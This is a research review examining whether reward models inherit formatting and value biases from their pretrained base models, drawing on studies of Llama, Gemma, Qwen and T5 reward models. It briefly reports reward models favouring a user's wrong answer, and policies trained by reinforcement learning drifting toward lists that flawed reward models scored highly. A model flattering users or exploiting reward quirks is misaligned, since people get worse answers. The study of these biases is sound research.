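The strongest evidence that reward models inherit preferences concerns values, not formatting. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at how each reward model ranked possible answers. They used two groups of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words are about individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion words are about relationships ("love", "friends").

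They first tested ten leading public reward models with 54 versions of the question. Compared with those built on Gemma, the models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

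Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the researchers trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same pairs, loss and settings for both. In the runs with about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved snapshot, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant.

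More data helped, though mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, in runs that ranged from 13,000 to 106,000. But a reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both after that many pairs, and on the Skywork data its gap didn't narrow at all.

The gap was also large in two existing reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But the researchers point out that the developers of those models had kept the layer that predicts the next word and added a penalty to preserve the network's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its original tendencies. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary pairs are too few to change those tendencies.

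Inherited formatting preferences might fade faster than inherited values. Few preference pairs compare love with freedom, but in many pairs only one response uses a list, and training on each of those pairs pushes the reward model's preference for lists toward whatever the labels support. If this is right, inheritance should matter most for formats that seldom differ within pairs, such as emojis and links.

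The researchers traced the value differences to the language models' own writing. Before any reward-model training, Llama was already more likely to answer with agency words and Gemma with communion words. To compare two language models token by token, they used the score

½ (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability of beginning its answer with the token and q is Llama's. A large negative score means that Gemma uses the token much more. For the "greatest thing" question, this comparison also turned up a difference in formatting.

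| Gemma 2 model compared with Llama 3.2 3B | Score for the bold marker | Score for "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | −0.506 | −0.386 |
| 9 billion parameters | −0.007 | −0.620 |
| 27 billion parameters | −0.001 | −0.644 |

A bold marker was the smallest Gemma model's most distinctive way to begin its answer, ahead of "Love". The probabilities can't be read directly from the scores, but 29% for Gemma and 1% for Llama would produce a score of almost exactly −0.506. If Llama's probability was 1%, the two larger Gemma models began with bold only about 1.7% and 1.1% of the time. The habit almost disappears in the larger models, while the difference for "Love" grows. On this one question, at least, the formatting habit was much less stable within the model family than the value was.

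The values a language model tended to express matched those that the reward model built on it scored highly. If the same holds for formatting, a reward model built on the smallest Gemma should favour bold more than one built on Llama 3.2 3B, but the study doesn't test this.

Fein and colleagues compared two eight-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models that share a training pipeline but were built on different pretrained models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right, the Llama version favored the user's answer 30.8% of the time and the Qwen version 23.7%. The pretrained model evidently affects more than the ranking of single words, although this result isn't about formatting either.

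### Favouring answers from the same model family

A reward model could also acquire a formatting bias by favouring text that resembles its pretrained model's writing. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had many reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. They couldn't make the answers equally good, so they compared the reward models' rankings. If Qwen's answers were simply better, every reward model should rank them higher, not just those built on Qwen.

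Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a Llama derivative from the Allen Institute for AI) each ranked answers from their own family a little higher than the other reward models did. The difference remained when the researchers grouped the reward models by preference data. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data also favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork collection did, probably because the Tulu data includes Tulu's own answers.

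This lean could look like a formatting preference. If a pretrained model uses a lot of bold and its reward model scores familiar-looking text higher, bold answers will tend to score higher. But the lean might have nothing to do with style, because a reward model is less likely to penalize a factual error if it learned the same error as the language model that wrote the answer. Matched pairs, which contain the same answer with and without bold, would help distinguish these explanations, because removing the bold leaves any factual errors in place.

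Fein and colleagues measured style more directly. They calculated how probable each answer was, per byte of text, under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means the answer reads more like that model's writing than like the others'. They compared these results with five reward models' scores, using 4,800 answers and ten language models.

The correlations were weak on average, with absolute values between 0.08 and 0.12 depending on the reward model. Each reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. Squaring these figures suggests that style is associated with about 1% of the variation in score rankings on average, and 4% to 16% for those language models. Some of this association may reflect the prompts, because the analysis pools answers to different questions. For example, answers to maths questions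 might be unusually predictable for Qwen and also get high scores.

This measure includes formatting, since bold markers and list hyphens count toward an answer's probability. Suppose one language model gives each opening bold marker a 30% probability, while the median for the others is 1%. Ten such markers in a 1,000-byte answer would raise its style measure by 10 × ln 30 / 1,000, or about 0.034 per byte. A reward model that favoured this language model's style might therefore seem to favour bold. Equally, it might have learned to favour bold from its labels, which would make it seem to favour this language model's style.

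The correlations also don't show that the pretrained model is the source. Fein and colleagues suggest reward models could learn the styles of the language models that wrote the preference data. Malik and colleagues' result is better evidence of inheritance because it held across training datasets, but they describe the effect as slight.

The choice of pretrained model can greatly affect how useful a reward model is for training. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu language model against different reward models. Its average score on a set of tasks was 54.1 before this training. Nine reasonably accurate reward models built on Tulu raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three built on the chat version of Llama 3.1 raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, despite scoring higher on the reward-model benchmark. A mismatch in style may be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate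 the effect of style, let alone formatting.

### Pretrained models that differ only by chance

Pretrained models from the same company can produce different reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, on human judgements of how helpful an assistant's answers were.

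The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But given the same 16 answers to a prompt, they often scored different ones highest.

| Size of T5 | Same top answer, same pretrained copy | Same top answer, different pretrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 62.0% | 40.6% |
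| 770 million parameters | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Pretraining left differences that the preference data didn't remove, but it wasn't the only source of variation. At the largest size, two reward models trained from the same pretrained copy chose different answers 45% of the time. Someone comparing one Llama reward model with one Gemma reward model could therefore mistake random variation between training runs for an inherited difference.

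In the same study, Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models against five reward models, one from each pretrained copy, and against the average of the five. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After training against three of the five reward models, or against the average, about half of the language model's answers were lists. The paper introduces this as one of several mistakes that all the reward models shared, but the evidence is weaker than that because only three of the five produced the large increase.

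The raters could still have taught the reward models to favour lists, even though lists appeared in about 8% of both winning and losing answers, because that rounded figure leaves room for a small difference. The reward models learned from roughly 22,000 pairs, so a surplus of half a percentage point among winners would be 110 pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, about 100 planted pairs raised the win rate for lists by 20 points, although those pairs differed only in the list. Even if the counts were exactly equal, raters could have preferred lists if the answers with lists were otherwise slightly worse.

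The language model could have learned to give more suggestions because suggestions scored well, and then written them as lists, so the reward models may not have favoured lists themselves. The differences between the five runs are also hard to interpret, because they could have come from the pretrained copies, the reward-model training or the reinforcement learning. Scoring matched pairs with all 25 reward models of the same size would show whether the preference for lists varied mainly between pretrained copies or among reward models trained from the same copy.

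### Looking for formatting inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a trained reward model for the signals that carry a bias. Fein and colleagues average the hidden states of answers with some feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p. They then remove that direction from the hidden state:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

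Removing a feature's direction p (a unit vector) from the hidden state h changes the score w · h by −(p · h)(w · p). Here p · h measures how strongly the feature is present in the hidden state, and w · p measures how much the score depends on it. If p represents formatting, p · h can already be large in a pretrained model, but w · p has no meaning until preference training begins.

Fein and colleagues used the method on length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list of options, but not on formatting. Across five reward models, removing one direction for length lowered the average absolute correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. They argue that a preference for a particular language model's style is too entangled with content for this simple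 correction to work. A formatting bias might therefore be easy to remove if it depends on a distinct signal for bold or lists, and harder if it is part of a general preference for familiar writing.

*SteerRM* (2026) offers some evidence that reward models have a distinct signal for formatting. It uses existing sparse-autoencoder dictionaries to find Markdown features in reward models, then suppresses those features. If a dictionary made from the original language model still identifies Markdown in the reward model, the network probably represented Markdown before it was trained on any preference pairs. Shinoda and colleagues located signals of bias in the early layers of reward models and edited fewer than 2% of the neurons. Early layers are a natural place to detect formatting, since a bold marker is just a pair of asterisks.

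These interventions can show that a reward model's score depends on an internal signal for formatting. They can't show when that dependence began, because suppressing the signal would reduce the preference whether it came from raters or from the pretrained model. Finding the same signal in the pretrained model would show only that the model represented formatting. To test whether the model already favoured formatting, a researcher could calculate g · Δh using preference pairs that contain no formatted answers.

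### An experiment on formatting itself

The direct test of the pretrained model's contribution would be to train several pretrained models on identical preference pairs and measure their formatting preferences on matched pairs before and after training. Zhang and colleagues found a 57.5% win rate for bold without any bold training examples, but that figure came from only one pretrained model. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested shared a dataset but varied widely in size, so comparing them would mix the effects of model family and size.

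Before training, the scoring weights are still zero or random, so an ordinary win rate can't be used. A researcher could instead measure how much more probability the language model assigns to the formatted version of each answer than to the plain one, and calculate g · Δh. If either measure predicted the win rate after training, that would be evidence that the reward model inherited the bias from the pretrained model.

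Each pretrained model would then need two kinds of training data, one with all formatted answers removed and one with ordinary pairs.

| Win rates on matched pairs after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Differ between pretrained models even without formatted training answers | Some pretrained models already favour formatting |
| Similar without formatted answers, but different with ordinary pairs | Some pretrained models learn the preference more readily, or are worse at recognising quality |
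| Similar with both kinds of data | The choice among these pretrained models matters little |

If the win rates were similar but well above 50% even without formatted answers, all the pretrained models might share the same disposition.

Differences in ability would complicate the second result. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same combined data, the best one built on the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9% on their benchmark, and the best one built on its chat version scored 72.8%. The researcher should therefore also compare accuracy on unformatted answers. Including both the original and chat versions of each model would help show whether a preference came from ordinary text or from earlier chat training. The researcher would also need several training runs per pretrained model, because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models varied a lot from run to run.

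Part of this experiment would take very little work, because the reward models from the controlled Llama and Gemma runs in the study of inherited values are public and anyone could score matched pairs with them. This would show whether the two pretrained models lead to different formatting preferences after identical training, but not whether those preferences were there at the start. The first snapshot in the Skywork runs came after 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each. A reward model can learn to favour lists from far fewer than 16,000 pairs, so a new run would need to save snapshots within the first few dozen steps.
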